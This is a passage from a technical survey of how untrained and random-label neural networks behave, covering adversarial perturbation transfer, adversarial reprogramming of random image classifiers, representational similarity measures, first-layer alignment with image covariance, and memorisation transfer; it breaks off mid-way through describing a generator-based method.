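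Perturbations that fool both networks exist. An attacker who knows both gradients can add the two steps, and because they are nearly perpendicular, the sum is only about 1.4 times as long as either. A perturbation that fools a hundred untrained networks at once would have to be about ten times as long as one that fools a single network, or 18% of the image's length. But the attacker needs every network's gradient to build it, and in a transfer attack has access only to network A.

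The calculation assumes fully connected networks. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so their gradients may vary in far fewer dimensions, which would raise the typical size of the cosine. The average cosine should still be zero, because standard initialisation usually draws the last layer's weights symmetrically around zero. For every random network, there is then an equally likely one with the signs of all its outputs flipped, and its gradients point the opposite way. Pixel noise may also be too weak a control for convolutional networks, which might respond more strongly to the patterns in another network's perturbation than to noise. Reversing the sign of the perturbation would be a stricter control, because it keeps the patterns and changes only the perturbation's direction.

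An experimenter also has to make sure the starting weights are independent. Two untrained networks built from the same random seed are identical, so every adversarial example transfers between them. With independent weights, any alignment has to arise during training, and BenShmuel's measurements suggest that it begins within the first few steps.

### Perturbations that work on many images

An untrained network's perturbations carry over surprisingly well from one image to another, although they don't carry over to other networks. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) computed a one-step perturbation for each image in a dataset, gave it that image's label, and tested whether a linear classifier could recover the labels from the perturbations alone.

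For a random network with one hidden layer, they proved that it can, with high probability. Let W be the table of first-layer weights and a the list of weights from the hidden neurons to the output. The gradient at image x is

∇f(x) = WᵀDₓa

where Dₓ keeps the neurons that are on for x and removes the rest. About half the neurons are on for any given image. The vector Wᵀa is what the gradient would be if all of them were on, and its dot product with the actual gradient is about ½ for every image. Since Wᵀa has length 1 and the gradient has length about √½, the angle between them is about 45 degrees. So the gradients at all images lean towards one common direction.

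An attack that raises the loss pushes the output down if the correct label is positive and up if it is negative. Perturbations for the negative class therefore lean towards Wᵀa and those for the positive class lean away from it, which is why a linear classifier can separate them. The same direction also works for attacking many images. A small step along Wᵀa changes the output about 71% as much as an equal step along the image's own gradient.

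Zhang and colleagues illustrated the effect with an untrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In a two-dimensional plot, its perturbations cluster by class, but the images do not. The researchers also extended the proof to very wide networks that fit their training data while their weights barely move from the starting values. The same vector, built from the starting weights, still separates the perturbations. With larger learning rates, the separation became less clean, but the perturbations remained much easier to classify than the images.

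An untrained network's common direction comes from its own random weights, so the directions of two networks are nearly perpendicular. A perturbation can therefore work across a whole dataset on one network and still fail on another.

### Reprogramming an untrained network

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced adversarial reprogramming in 2019. In this attack, the attacker makes a network perform a different task, rather than just give a wrong answer, without changing its weights. The attacker designs one fixed pattern of pixels, called the program, and combines it with every input. To classify handwritten digits, for example, the attacker can place a small image of each digit in the middle of the program and decide in advance which of the network's original classes will stand for which digit. Networks trained on ImageNet classified digits well in this way.

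Untrained networks with the same architectures mostly did poorly when reprogrammed, and two later groups also got much worse results from random networks than from trained ones. This suggested that reprogramming relies on something the network has learned. But Elsayed and colleagues were surprised by the failure, because random networks are known to compute rich functions of their inputs. They suspected that poor scaling of the random weights might explain it.

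Englert and Lazić, in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), showed that untrained networks can be reprogrammed after all. Their theorem concerns a random ReLU network with one hidden layer no wider than the input. The new task has two classes, represented by two opposite patterns of positive and negative pixel values, φ and −φ. Each example is a copy of one of these patterns with many of its signs flipped at random. The construction works as follows:

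1. Call a hidden neuron helpful if, whenever the clean pattern of either class activates it, it pushes the output towards the correct answer. For neuron j, with incoming weights w_j and outgoing weight a_j, this means that a_j(w_j · φ) is positive.
2. Choose a program p for which w_j · p is zero for every helpful neuron and negative for every unhelpful one. Such a program exists because the layer has no more neurons than the input has dimensions.
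3. Add p to every input. It leaves the helpful neurons alone and reduces the contribution of the others.

If the network's width and the task's difficulty grow slowly enough, the expected accuracy approaches 100% as the inputs get larger. However, the program's length is likely to be about √d, comparable to that of a whole image whose pixel values have a typical size of 1, so it isn't a subtle perturbation.

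Englert and Lazić then tried six standard architectures with random weights, including ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, on handwritten digits. The results depended on the batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale activations using stored averages. With suitable starting values for these layers and the better of two ways of combining image and program, all six networks came fairly close to the test accuracy reported earlier for ImageNet-trained networks. The earlier failures may therefore have come from how those networks were initialised. Englert and Lazić also proved that training can make reprogramming fail. In a two-layer network trained for long enough on certain easily separated data, every active neuron ends up pointing in one of only two directions, which gives an attacker few ways to control the network's output.

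The program in the theorem uses the network's own weights to sort its neurons into helpful and unhelpful ones. In a second random network, the same program would raise some neurons and lower others regardless of whether they help, so there is no reason to expect it to transfer.

### Similar representations from unrelated weights

Hidden layers behave differently, because a wide random layer largely preserves the relations between images whatever its particular weights are. Suppose two images are at an angle θ to each other, and we pass them through a ReLU layer with Gaussian weights. If the layer has many neurons, the cosine between the two lists of activations will be close to

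cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

The formula contains no weights, so every wide layer of this kind applies the same rule. Two perpendicular images come out with a cosine of about 0.32, and two images at 60 degrees go from a cosine of 0.5 to about 0.61. Two untrained networks with the same design therefore produce almost the same table of image similarities. Linear CKA compares these tables, so it should be close to 1 for such a pair, even though their input gradients are nearly perpendicular. The direction of an attack can differ between the networks because it depends on the individual weights, rather than on an average over all of them as the table does.

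Applying the rule again raises the cosine of the perpendicular pair from 0.32 to 0.49, and further layers push it towards 1. This fits with the finding that very deep random networks can give nearly the same output for every input. Such a network may give most images the same label, so two untrained networks could agree on most images or on hardly any, depending on whether they favour the same class.

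Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) reported an early sign of shared structure in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They compared the same layer in two networks by looking for the largest groups of neurons that could reproduce each other's activations as weighted sums, within a set error. Their similarity score is the share of all neurons in these groups. Two untrained networks showed some similarity, while an untrained network and a trained one showed much less. The researchers suggested that some resemblance is expected because both untrained networks draw their many neurons from the same distribution.

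Mahner and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They recorded each network's activations just before the final layer for 22,248 photographs of everyday objects, and summarised the network's image similarities as 50 patterns. Each pattern gives every photograph a weight, so one might have high weights for food and another for round objects. They matched patterns one to one between each pair of networks, measured how closely the matched patterns agreed, and corrected for the agreement that shuffled images would produce. A score of 1 would mean that every network had the same patterns.

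| What they scored | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 162 trained networks | 0.030 |
| Main components of the raw pixels | 162 trained networks | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks, 79 architectures | 162 trained networks | 0.047 |
| Trained networks | each other | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks, 79 architectures | each other | 0.223 |

Untrained networks share patterns with one another far more than chance would predict. The low score mentioned earlier came from comparing them with trained networks. All 79 architectures were distinct, so the agreement doesn't require identical designs, though many of the architectures belong to the same families.

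The scores of 0.223 for untrained networks and 0.196 for trained ones come from different sets of networks, so they don't show that training makes networks less alike. The trained set is more varied in what its members learned. It includes 25 networks trained on separate visual tasks, such as removing noise, whose low scores pull the average down. The score of 0.047 is more informative, because it shows that the patterns shared among untrained networks are mostly different from those shared among trained networks.

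We can't tell from these scores how much the untrained networks add to what is already in the images, because Mahner and colleagues compared the raw pixels only with trained networks. If the pixels also scored well against untrained networks, much of the 0.223 might come from brightness and colour passing through random layers.

### Comparisons with the visual system

The same study tested how well the patterns predict activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. The average correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.162 for untrained networks and 0.355 for trained ones. Untrained networks therefore reached nearly half the correlation of trained ones but explained only about a fifth as much variance. Trained networks that shared more patterns with the others also predicted the recordings better, with a correlation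 of 0.74. Untrained networks showed almost no such relationship, with a correlation of 0.06.

When people picked the odd one out of three objects, untrained networks predicted their choice 35.2% of the time and trained networks 43.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Although the untrained networks were barely above chance, those that shared more patterns with each other predicted better (correlation 0.67). Even without learning, then, the architecture and the images may produce some structure that matters for human judgments.

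Some studies have reported that untrained networks match or beat trained ones as models of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces one such result to a choice about normalisation. The original comparison used an untrained network whose batch-normalisation averages had never been calibrated. This network beat a trained one on images 224 pixels wide, but not on images 32 pixels wide, the size used in training. The follow-up found that the similarity tables mostly reflected how strongly each image activated the network overall, especially for the untrained network. Normalisation also affected the reprogramming results, so calling a baseline "untrained" doesn't fully specify it.

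### First layers that stay close to random

Two networks have the least room to differ in their first layer. Wang, Hu and colleagues attributed the relatively high similarity of early layers in trained networks to their shared input and the small number of weights in each filter. A first-layer filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights. If a layer has 64 such filters, even random ones, a weighted sum of them can almost certainly reproduce any other filter of that size. Two such layers would therefore have perfect CCA similarity before the nonlinearity, trained or not.

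CKA is stricter, but it can also be high. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, note that Kornblith and colleagues found a CKA slightly above 0.8 between the first layers of a trained and an untrained ten-layer network on CIFAR-10. Sharon and Dar trained their own networks for up to 4,000 epochs, continuing long after the networks had fitted the training images, and compared each layer with itself at different points in training.

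When a ResNet-18 was trained with the Adam optimiser, its first layer moved away from its starting representation and later came back towards it. Once the network had fitted its training data, the first layer was more similar to its random starting state than to its state when the network performed best on new images. Its CKA similarity to the starting state could be close to 1. The similarity was also high with a different random initialisation not used in training, so the layer hadn't merely kept traces of its own starting weights.

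This late return towards randomness appeared in sufficiently wide convolutional networks, but not in narrower versions of ResNet-18 or in a vision transformer. It also disappeared when Sharon and Dar used ordinary stochastic gradient descent or effectively switched off Adam's adjustment of step sizes, although first layers trained with gradient descent still had very high CKA scores throughout training.

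The first layer may still have learned something even when its CKA with its random state is high. Sharon and Dar also trained linear classifiers on the layer's activations at different epochs and compared the labels these gave to points between training images. This measure varied more over training than CKA did, and the renewed similarity to the random state was temporary. Chowers and Weiss (2023) examined the filters themselves and found that trained first layers had a consistent form across architectures, very different from their random starting form. Sharon and Dar attribute the disagreement to their own much longer training, though the two studies also measured different things.

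Trained networks can resemble untrained ones beyond the first layer. In experiments on synthetic images, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that trained networks were more similar to untrained ones than to networks trained on a different task, although the similarity was moderate.

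## What a network learns from random labels

Training on random labels changes a network's weights, even though it can't teach the network to classify new images. Some of these changes depend on the images rather than the labels, so two networks could share them even if their labels are unrelated. The clearest evidence is for the first layer, where Maennel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the images determine the directions along which the trained weights vary.

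### How the first layer comes to reflect the images

Let x be the list of numbers that a first-layer neuron receives, which is the whole image in a fully connected network and a small patch in a convolutional one. The covariance matrix Σ_x describes how these numbers vary together. Its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular directions along which the components of x are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues σ₁², σ₂², … are the variances along those directions.

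Image patches vary far more in some directions than in others. For CIFAR-10 patches of 5 × 5 pixels, Maennel and colleagues measured a variance of 12.3 along the first eigenvector, 1.45 along the second and 0.096 along the twelfth. The first direction is probably overall brightness, since neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together.

Now pick a training run at random, pick a neuron at random from its first layer, and let w be that neuron's incoming weights after training. The proposition is that

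E[w] = 0, and Σ_w = E[wwᵀ] is aligned with Σ_x

Aligned means that every eigenvector of Σ_x is also an eigenvector of Σ_w. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. For a convolutional layer, the patches must also not overlap and must be independent of one another.
- The labels are independent of the inputs.
- The distribution of the starting weights in the first layer looks the same after any rotation, as it does for independent Gaussian weights of equal variance.
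- The training rule doesn't depend on which axes we use to describe the input. Ordinary gradient descent meets this condition.

The argument is easiest to follow when the eigenvalues are all different:

1. Let G be the reflection that reverses one eigenvector of Σ_x and leaves the others alone. A Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric along each eigenvector, so the reflected training set is exactly as probable as the original one with the same labels. This step needs random labels. If the labels depended on the images, reflecting the images but keeping the labels would usually give a different task.
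2. The reflected starting weights are also as probable as the original ones.
3. Compare an original training run with a second run in which we apply G to every input and to every first-layer weight vector. The first layer uses its inputs only through dot products, and (Gw) · (Gx) = w · x. Every neuron therefore has the same activation in both runs, and the loss is the same.
4. The gradient for each reflected weight vector is the reflection of the original gradient. After one step of training, the weights in the second run are still reflections of those in the first, and the same is true after any number of steps.
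5. The two runs are equally probable, so w and Gw are equally probable results of training. Let wᵢ be the part of w that lies along vᵢ. Reversing vᵢ gives E[wᵢ] = −E[wᵢ], so the mean is zero. It also gives E[wᵢwⱼ] = −E[wᵢwⱼ] for any other direction j, so the weights are uncorrelated between the data's eigenvectors. Σ_w therefore has the same eigenvectors as Σ_x.

If the data have equal variance in several directions, the same argument applies to rotations among those directions, so the trained weights must also have equal variance in all of them.

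Maennel and colleagues note that the proof also covers momentum and ordinary weight decay. They also include Adam, but its usual form adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. That adjustment depends on the choice of axes, so the covariance result doesn't follow for Adam.

The proposition describes an average over many runs, and a single network of finite width only approximates it. It also doesn't show that training has changed anything. An untrained layer's weights have the same variance in every direction, so every direction is an eigenvector of their covariance and the layer is already aligned with any data. Training can only make a difference by changing the eigenvalues of Σ_w, so that the weights vary more along some of the data's eigenvectors than others.

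Because Σ_w depends on the images, two random-label networks may concentrate their weights on the same patterns. But the weights have zero mean, so a neuron is as likely to respond positively to a pattern as negatively.

### Checking the alignment in real networks

Real images aren't Gaussian and convolutional patches usually overlap, so Maennel and colleagues needed a way to measure how far a trained layer departs from perfect alignment. Angles between matching eigenvectors would be a poor choice because individual eigenvectors are hard to determine from a limited sample when their eigenvalues are close. For example, in two groups of 30 networks trained in the same way, the first eigenvectors of the weights had a cosine of 0.974, but the eleventh had a cosine of only 0.598.

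Their misalignment score compares Σ_w with the nearest covariance matrix that has the data's eigenvectors. The distance they use is ½ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_w + Σ_w⁻¹Σ) − d, where Σ is the aligned matrix and d is the number of inputs. This distance reflects how easily one could tell samples from two Gaussians with these covariances apart. Choosing the best Σ gives

M = Σᵢ √[(vᵢᵀΣ_w vᵢ)(vᵢᵀΣ_w⁻¹vᵢ)] − d

when the data's eigenvalues are all different. Each term in the sum is 1 if vᵢ is an eigenvector of Σ_w, and larger otherwise. Suppose there are two inputs, and the weights have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction. If these directions match the data's eigenvectors, M is 0. If they are rotated by 45 degrees, each term is √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25, so M is 0.5. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the score.

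Maennel and colleagues applied the score to a small convolutional network with 256 first-layer filters, trained on CIFAR-10. Throughout training, the misalignment between the filters and the data was much smaller than the misalignment between the filters and a randomly chosen set of perpendicular directions. The filters had therefore come to vary by different amounts along the data's eigenvectors. The same happened with true labels. Maennel and colleagues suggest that this is because a 3 × 3 pixel patch is almost independent of the image's class, so even true labels are nearly random relative to the first layer's input.

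The alignment is hard to see in individual filters. In the pooled filters of 70 networks trained on random labels, however, the leading eigenvectors of the weights visibly resembled eigenvectors of the image patches, or combinations of two of them.

What remains to be described is how much the weights vary along each eigenvector. Maennel and colleagues define a function f that takes the standard deviation σᵢ of the data along vᵢ to the standard deviation τᵢ of the weights along it:

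f(σᵢ) = τᵢ = √(vᵢᵀΣ_w vᵢ)

In experiments with Gaussian inputs, this function typically rose and then fell, although in some settings it only rose or only fell. So the weights typically varied most along directions where the data had fairly large variance, but not the largest. Maennel and colleagues offer two reasons but no formal argument. Directions with more variance produce larger gradients, so weights grow faster along them. But if weights also grew along a direction that already dominates the input, that direction would mask the others, and training seems to compensate for this.

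The function had a similar but less smooth shape on CIFAR-10. To find out why, they cut the images into separate patches and shuffled the patches between images, which removed the correlations between neighbours. The curve was then close to the Gaussian one. The irregularities appeared with intact images and grew when the patches overlapped. Random and true labels gave broadly similar curves, which suggests that much of what a first layer ordinarily learns comes from the images.

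### Small changes in early layers

Other measurements suggest that early layers learn little from random labels. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) trained a network with four convolutional blocks on CIFAR-10 and used CKA to compare each layer with its starting state. They varied the randomness by spreading each true class evenly over more and more labels, until the labels carried no information about the class. The more random the labels, the less the representations changed, especially in the early layers. They concluded that memorisation happens mainly in the last layer, although the earlier layers changed more when there was a larger number of random labels to memorise.

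This doesn't contradict the alignment result, because CKA is not very sensitive to the kind of change that alignment involves. Consider a wide first layer before its nonlinearity. If its weights have standard deviation τᵢ along the data's i-th eigenvector, its linear CKA with an untrained layer is

CKA = Σᵢ σᵢ⁴τᵢ² / √(Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴τᵢ⁴)

The fourth powers give the most variable direction in the data a very large influence on CKA. For example, with the twelve largest variances that Maennel and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 patches, if training doubled the variance of the weights along every direction except the first, the CKA between the trained and untrained layers would still be 0.99. If training quadrupled the variance along those eleven directions, the CKA would be 0.90. A layer can therefore adapt substantially to the less dominant patterns in the images with only a small change in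 CKA.

The two studies also make different comparisons, so both can be right. Goerttler and Obermayer found that random labels change early layers less than true labels do, whereas Maennel and colleagues compared random-label networks with untrained ones. The disagreement is over interpretation. Goerttler and Obermayer treat a larger change in early layers as a sign that the network has learned structure, but the alignment result shows that a network can learn structure from the images even when the labels have none.

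Random labels had the opposite effect on a network that had already learned the true classes. Goerttler and Obermayer trained such a network further on 5,000 other images, and it changed more when more of the labels were random. With completely random labels, its final representations were closer to its random initial state than to its state after learning the true classes. Fitting random labels can therefore remove structure that is useful for recognising objects.

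### Rank and agreement between layers

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, looked at whole weight matrices, including those in deeper layers. Any weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts,

W = Σⱼ sⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ

where each part responds to one input direction vⱼ and produces an output along uⱼ with strength sⱼ. The strengths are the singular values of the matrix. If pⱼ is each strength's share of the total, the normalised effective rank is

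−(1/R) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where R is the number of nonzero strengths. It is low when a few parts dominate and high when many contribute about equally.

Yunis trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network on true and random labels. The middle layers had a higher effective rank with random labels, most clearly in the fully connected network. He suggests that images of the same true class share structure, which shows up in the weights. Random labels don't follow this structure, so a network probably needs more directions to tell the images apart. Since untrained weight matrices also have a high effective rank, random-label networks may stay closer to their starting state on this measure, much as Goerttler and Obermayer found with CKA.

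He also measured alignment between neighbouring layers. If uⱼ is an output direction of one layer and v′ⱼ is the corresponding input direction of the next, then |uⱼ · v′ⱼ| measures how well they match. A high value for the strongest directions means that the next layer responds most to what the previous layer amplifies most. With true labels, this alignment appeared in the middle layers and lasted throughout training, while with random labels it appeared and then faded. The results were similar but weaker in the other two networks, and the recurrent network never fitted its random labels completely.

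Maennel and colleagues proved a different kind of alignment, between the first layer's weights and the images. The weights could stay aligned with the images while neighbouring layers stop matching each other, so a mismatch between layers isn't evidence against their result.

### Faster training afterwards

If random labels teach a network something about images, what it learns should help with a later task. *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2018) proposed pre-training on random labels, on the hypothesis that memorising one set of labels makes a network build a basic infrastructure for memorising others. A simpler possible explanation for any benefit is that training with the usual classification loss tends to enlarge the weights, which can act like a higher learning rate in the next task.

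Maennel and colleagues controlled for this by scaling each layer's weights back to their original overall size before the second task. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 10,000 different images with either true or new random labels. The rescaling reduced the benefit, but the network still learned faster than one starting from scratch. They then replaced the trained filters with random ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance, Σ_w. This reproduced the remaining benefit within measurement error, so in this network almost everything useful that the first layer had learned was in Σ_w.

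They next tried to build useful filters from the images alone, without training on random labels. For a network with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each, they used the 16 leading eigenvectors of the image patches as the first layer's filters, then passed the images through that layer and repeated the procedure for the next layer. The table shows the accuracy on 20,000 images with true labels after 100 and 1,000 training steps.

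| Starting filters in the three layers | Training accuracy, 100 steps | Training accuracy, 1,000 steps | Test accuracy, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random filters | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| Filters trained on random labels | 41% | 78% | 57% |
| 16 leading eigenvectors | 41% | 68% | 56% |
| 16 eigenvectors with the least variance | 15% | 47% | 44% |

The leading eigenvectors matched random-label training after 100 steps, but after 1,000 steps they gave only about half its advantage in training accuracy. The choice of eigenvectors clearly matters, since those with the least variance did worse than ordinary random filters. But random-label training seems to teach deeper networks something beyond the leading eigenvectors, at least for fitting the training images.

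Training on random labels can also slow later training. Maennel and colleagues trained the convolutional network VGG16 on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 others. It learned the second task faster with one choice of starting weights and five random classes, but more slowly with another choice of starting weights and 50 random classes. In both cases, its final test accuracy on true labels was lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

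They attribute the slowdown to specialisation in the later layers. During random-label training, neurons in these layers came to respond to fewer images. In the cases with a slowdown, many of them became inactive as soon as the labels changed and stayed that way, because an inactive ReLU neuron passes no gradient back to its incoming weights. This left the network with less usable capacity, which could hide any benefit from the earlier layers. Widening the later layer reduced the problem, which supports the explanation.

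The benefit was common across a wide range of settings on CIFAR-10, but the results on ImageNet are less clear. Every ResNet18 learned ImageNet faster after training on random labels, but larger weights may explain those gains. The researchers hadn't rescaled this network's weights because they saw no obvious way to do so without changing its predictions. VGG16 benefited in some ImageNet settings and suffered in others. In experiments with fewer images, only ResNet18 improved.

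*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) reports that, after a warm-up period, each epoch spent memorising one set of random labels saved about one epoch when the network later memorised another. This held across four random labellings and when the two tasks used different images. But the benefit disappeared when the researchers redrew the labels after every epoch of the first task.

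This last result limits what the alignment proof can explain. Labels redrawn every epoch are still independent of the images, so the symmetry argument also applies to them. Sharing the data's eigenvectors is therefore not enough to speed up later training. The labels apparently have to stay fixed long enough for the network to start fitting them, and this presumably affects how strongly the weights vary along each eigenvector or what the later layers learn.

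Two results conflict more directly with the idea that the benefit comes from image statistics. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that memorising some examples helps a network memorise others even when every input consists of random pixels. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* also found some benefit from first training on random-pixel images, though not at the one-for-one rate. Independent random pixels have the same variance in every direction, so their covariance gives the first layer no direction to prefer, and something else must be responsible, such as larger weights or changes in deeper layers. The covariance explanation may well be correct for the small network in which Maennel and colleagues tested it, but it can't fully explain transfer between memorisation tasks.

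### Worse features when the network stays fixed

A different test is to freeze the trained network and measure how well its representations separate the true classes. Training on random labels usually hurts performance on this test. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet18 on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar representations.

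Before training, this gave an accuracy of 36.9% using the representations after the first of the network's four stages, and 36.2% using those after the fourth. After random-label training, the accuracies were 34.3% and 14.9%. The early layers had lost little, but the representations after the last stage had become almost useless for telling the true classes apart.

Umar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a measure called information imbalance. For each image, they find its nearest neighbour in representation A and see how that neighbour ranks by distance in representation B. If r is the average rank, counting from zero, then for N images

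Δ(A → B) ≈ 2r / N

A value near 0 means that images close together in A are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that A gives no information about distances in B. The measure is asymmetric, and Umar and colleagues treat A as the more informative representation if Δ(A → B) is smaller than Δ(B → A).

They compared networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST with true or random labels, to networks whose hidden weights were random and fixed. The networks had 5 to 30 times as many parameters as training images. At the lowest ratio, representations from random labels and from random weights were about equally informative. At the higher ratios, those from random labels became less informative as the training set and network grew together. A classifier trained on the true labels also did consistently worse with representations from random labels than with those from random weights, although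 the gap narrowed in the largest networks. Representations from true labels, by contrast, became nearly equivalent to those from random weights.

Random-label training can worsen a network's representations and still speed up later training. If the weights stay fixed, any information that random-label training has obscured remains obscured. Further training can adapt the weights, though, and a good starting point for that need not already separate the classes. Maennel and colleagues saw lower test accuracy in VGG16, which suggests that some of the damage can persist even after further training.

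Allerbo and Schön (2025), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They trained networks without the true labels, added those labels only at the end, and still got useful classifiers. Their method rests on writing a network's prediction for a new image x* as a weighted sum of the training labels:

f(x*) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x*) yᵢ

With a squared-error loss, a small step of gradient descent changes the prediction for x* by an amount proportional to

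Σᵢ k(x*, xᵢ) · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where k(x*, xᵢ) is the dot product between the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at the two images. It measures how much a correction at one image also changes the output at the other. By adding up these changes over training, one can find the weights sᵢ(x*). Allerbo and Schön trained on random labels, recorded the resulting weights, and then put the true labels into the sum. They used a related calculation for the classification loss.

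The experiments used networks with one hidden layer and 500 training images at a time. Median accuracy on MNIST was 75%, compared with 82% for ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 it was 33%, compared with 32%. Random forests, which use the labels to decide how to divide up the inputs, did much worse without the true labels, falling from 83% to 29% on MNIST.

This shows that the images and the network's architecture can supply most of what these small classifiers need, but it is weak evidence about what random labels add, because labels consisting only of zeros gave virtually the same results for neural networks. Allerbo and Schön also stopped training when the predictions for new inputs varied about as much as the labels, so their networks didn't have to fit the random labels completely. The result therefore doesn't contradict Umar and colleagues, who used the hidden representations directly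 and compared them with those of random networks. Both studies suggest that in networks with one hidden layer, true labels may add little to what the images and architecture already provide.

### Data augmentation changes the result

So far, each image has appeared in the same form in every epoch. Researchers usually apply data augmentation, randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring an image each time the network receives it. Maennel and colleagues left this out because it gives the network extra information. If every altered version of a frog picture has the same random label, such as "truck", the network can learn which changes to ignore.

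Anagnostidis and colleagues found that augmentation reverses the effect of random labels on the representations. They divided each network into a large encoder and a small final part, the projector, and tested the encoder's output. They also measured how much augmentation changed this output, by dividing the average distance between two altered versions of an image by the average distance between different images. A lower ratio means the altered versions produce more similar outputs, relative to different images.

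| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy from nearest neighbours | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.6% | 0.867 |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 0.989 |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% | 0.680 |
| True labels | 83.6% | 0.912 |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% | 0.691 |

When trained without augmentation, the random-label network placed two versions of one image almost as far apart as two different images. When trained with augmentation, it was about as insensitive to the alterations as the true-label network, and its representations separated the true classes far better than those of an untrained network. It still fitted all the random labels, but almost entirely in the projector, and the encoder's representations showed little trace of them.

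Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, since augmentation produces more versions of each image than the network can memorise one by one in the available training time. As evidence, they gave each version its own random label and found that the network could no longer fit the labels once there were enough versions. When all versions of an image shared a label, the network could succeed by learning to treat them alike, and its representations improved as the number of versions increased. In one run, the loss and the quality of the representations didn't improve for about 3,000 epochs, then both improved quickly.

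The altered versions of an image also have to resemble one another. Anagnostidis and colleagues took 1,000 images and replaced the altered versions of each with 50 photographs of the same true class, all sharing one random label. These photographs gave more varied examples of the class than crops of a single picture could, but the resulting representations scored only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images. With ordinary augmentation, the network therefore seems to have learned mainly which small alterations to ignore, and this happened to be useful for recognising objects.

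Augmentation is thus another condition to match when comparing random-label and true-label networks. If only the true-label networks are trained with it, they may agree more with one another because they have learned to ignore the same alterations, and an experimenter could mistake this agreement for an effect of the correct labels.

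## Whether separately trained random-label networks resemble each other

There is evidence that two random-label networks that start from different random weights resemble each other, but only in their early layers. We might expect a resemblance if the images shape the first-layer weights of every such network in the same way, but the one observed may not come from training. The later layers differ widely, and so do the networks' predictions on new images, even when both networks have learned the same random labels.

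### Comparing hidden layers

Morcos and colleagues also compared the hidden layers of their five true-label and five random-label networks. Each network had eleven convolutional layers, from 64 filters in the first to 512 in the last. The random-label networks all trained on the same random labels. The networks in each group started from different random weights, and all ten reached almost zero training loss. For each layer, the researchers averaged each filter's activations over all image positions, then computed the PWCCA distance for the ten pairs within each group and the 25 mixed pairs.

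In the early layers, pairs of true-label networks, pairs of random-label networks and mixed pairs were all equally close. In the later layers, true-label networks were well apart, but much closer to each other than random-label networks were. Random-label networks were as far from each other as from true-label networks, so training two networks on the same 50,000 arbitrary labels made their later layers no more similar than training them on two unrelated sets of labels.

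These distances come from the training images, so the random-label networks represented the images differently while giving them the same labels.

The result depends somewhat on the measure. Cosine and Euclidean distances, which don't allow for linear transformations between layers, did not show the difference between the groups. An unweighted CCA average showed the same broad pattern as PWCCA, but it made the early layers look less similar and did not show that true-label networks become more alike in the last two layers.

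Morcos and colleagues suggest that the early layers agree because a network needs detectors for edges and similar features whatever the labels are. But this comparison didn't include untrained networks, so we can't tell from it whether training produced the agreement. As explained earlier, even random first layers of this size have perfect CCA similarity before the nonlinearity.

Without the missing group, we also can't tell whether fitting random labels makes the networks' later layers more similar, less similar, or neither.

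Morcos and colleagues did include untrained networks in a separate experiment on width, where they compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer of each network. As the networks became wider, the distance between untrained networks fell from about 0.67 to 0.63, and the distance between those trained on true labels fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. Ordinary training therefore made the final layers more alike at every width. The experiment had no random-label networks, so we don't know where they would fall on the same scale.

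### Answers to new images

Random-label networks also differ in their predictions for unseen images. *Memorization in image classification* describes 20 convolutional networks that learned the same random CIFAR-10 labels and differed only in their starting weights. The study measures their disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, extended from two networks to all 20. This divergence is largest when the networks confidently predict different classes.

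On the training images, the networks diverged for a while and then agreed almost perfectly. On test images, they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across different starting weights, the labels they gave to test images were spread evenly over the ten classes.

This rules out one simple account of memorisation, in which each network labels a new image by finding the most similar training image and repeating its label, and all the networks measure similarity in the same way. Such networks would agree on new images too, because they have memorised the same labels. So at the very least, the networks don't share a measure of similarity.

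Natural images may still push random-label networks slightly towards the same answers. The study also calculates how much 20 equally confident networks would disagree if each chose its preferred class at random. Networks trained on random pixels came close to this level on new random-pixel images, while random-label networks trained on natural images disagreed less. However, the calculation is only a rough reference, and differences in confidence between the networks might also explain the gap. True-label networks disagreed far less than either group.

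Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, tested new images that one network associates strongly with a particular class. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a generator on the CIFAR-10 images, so that it turns lists of random numbers into realistic pictures.
2. Adjust the numbers until the generated picture makes network A's output for a chosen class as high as possible.
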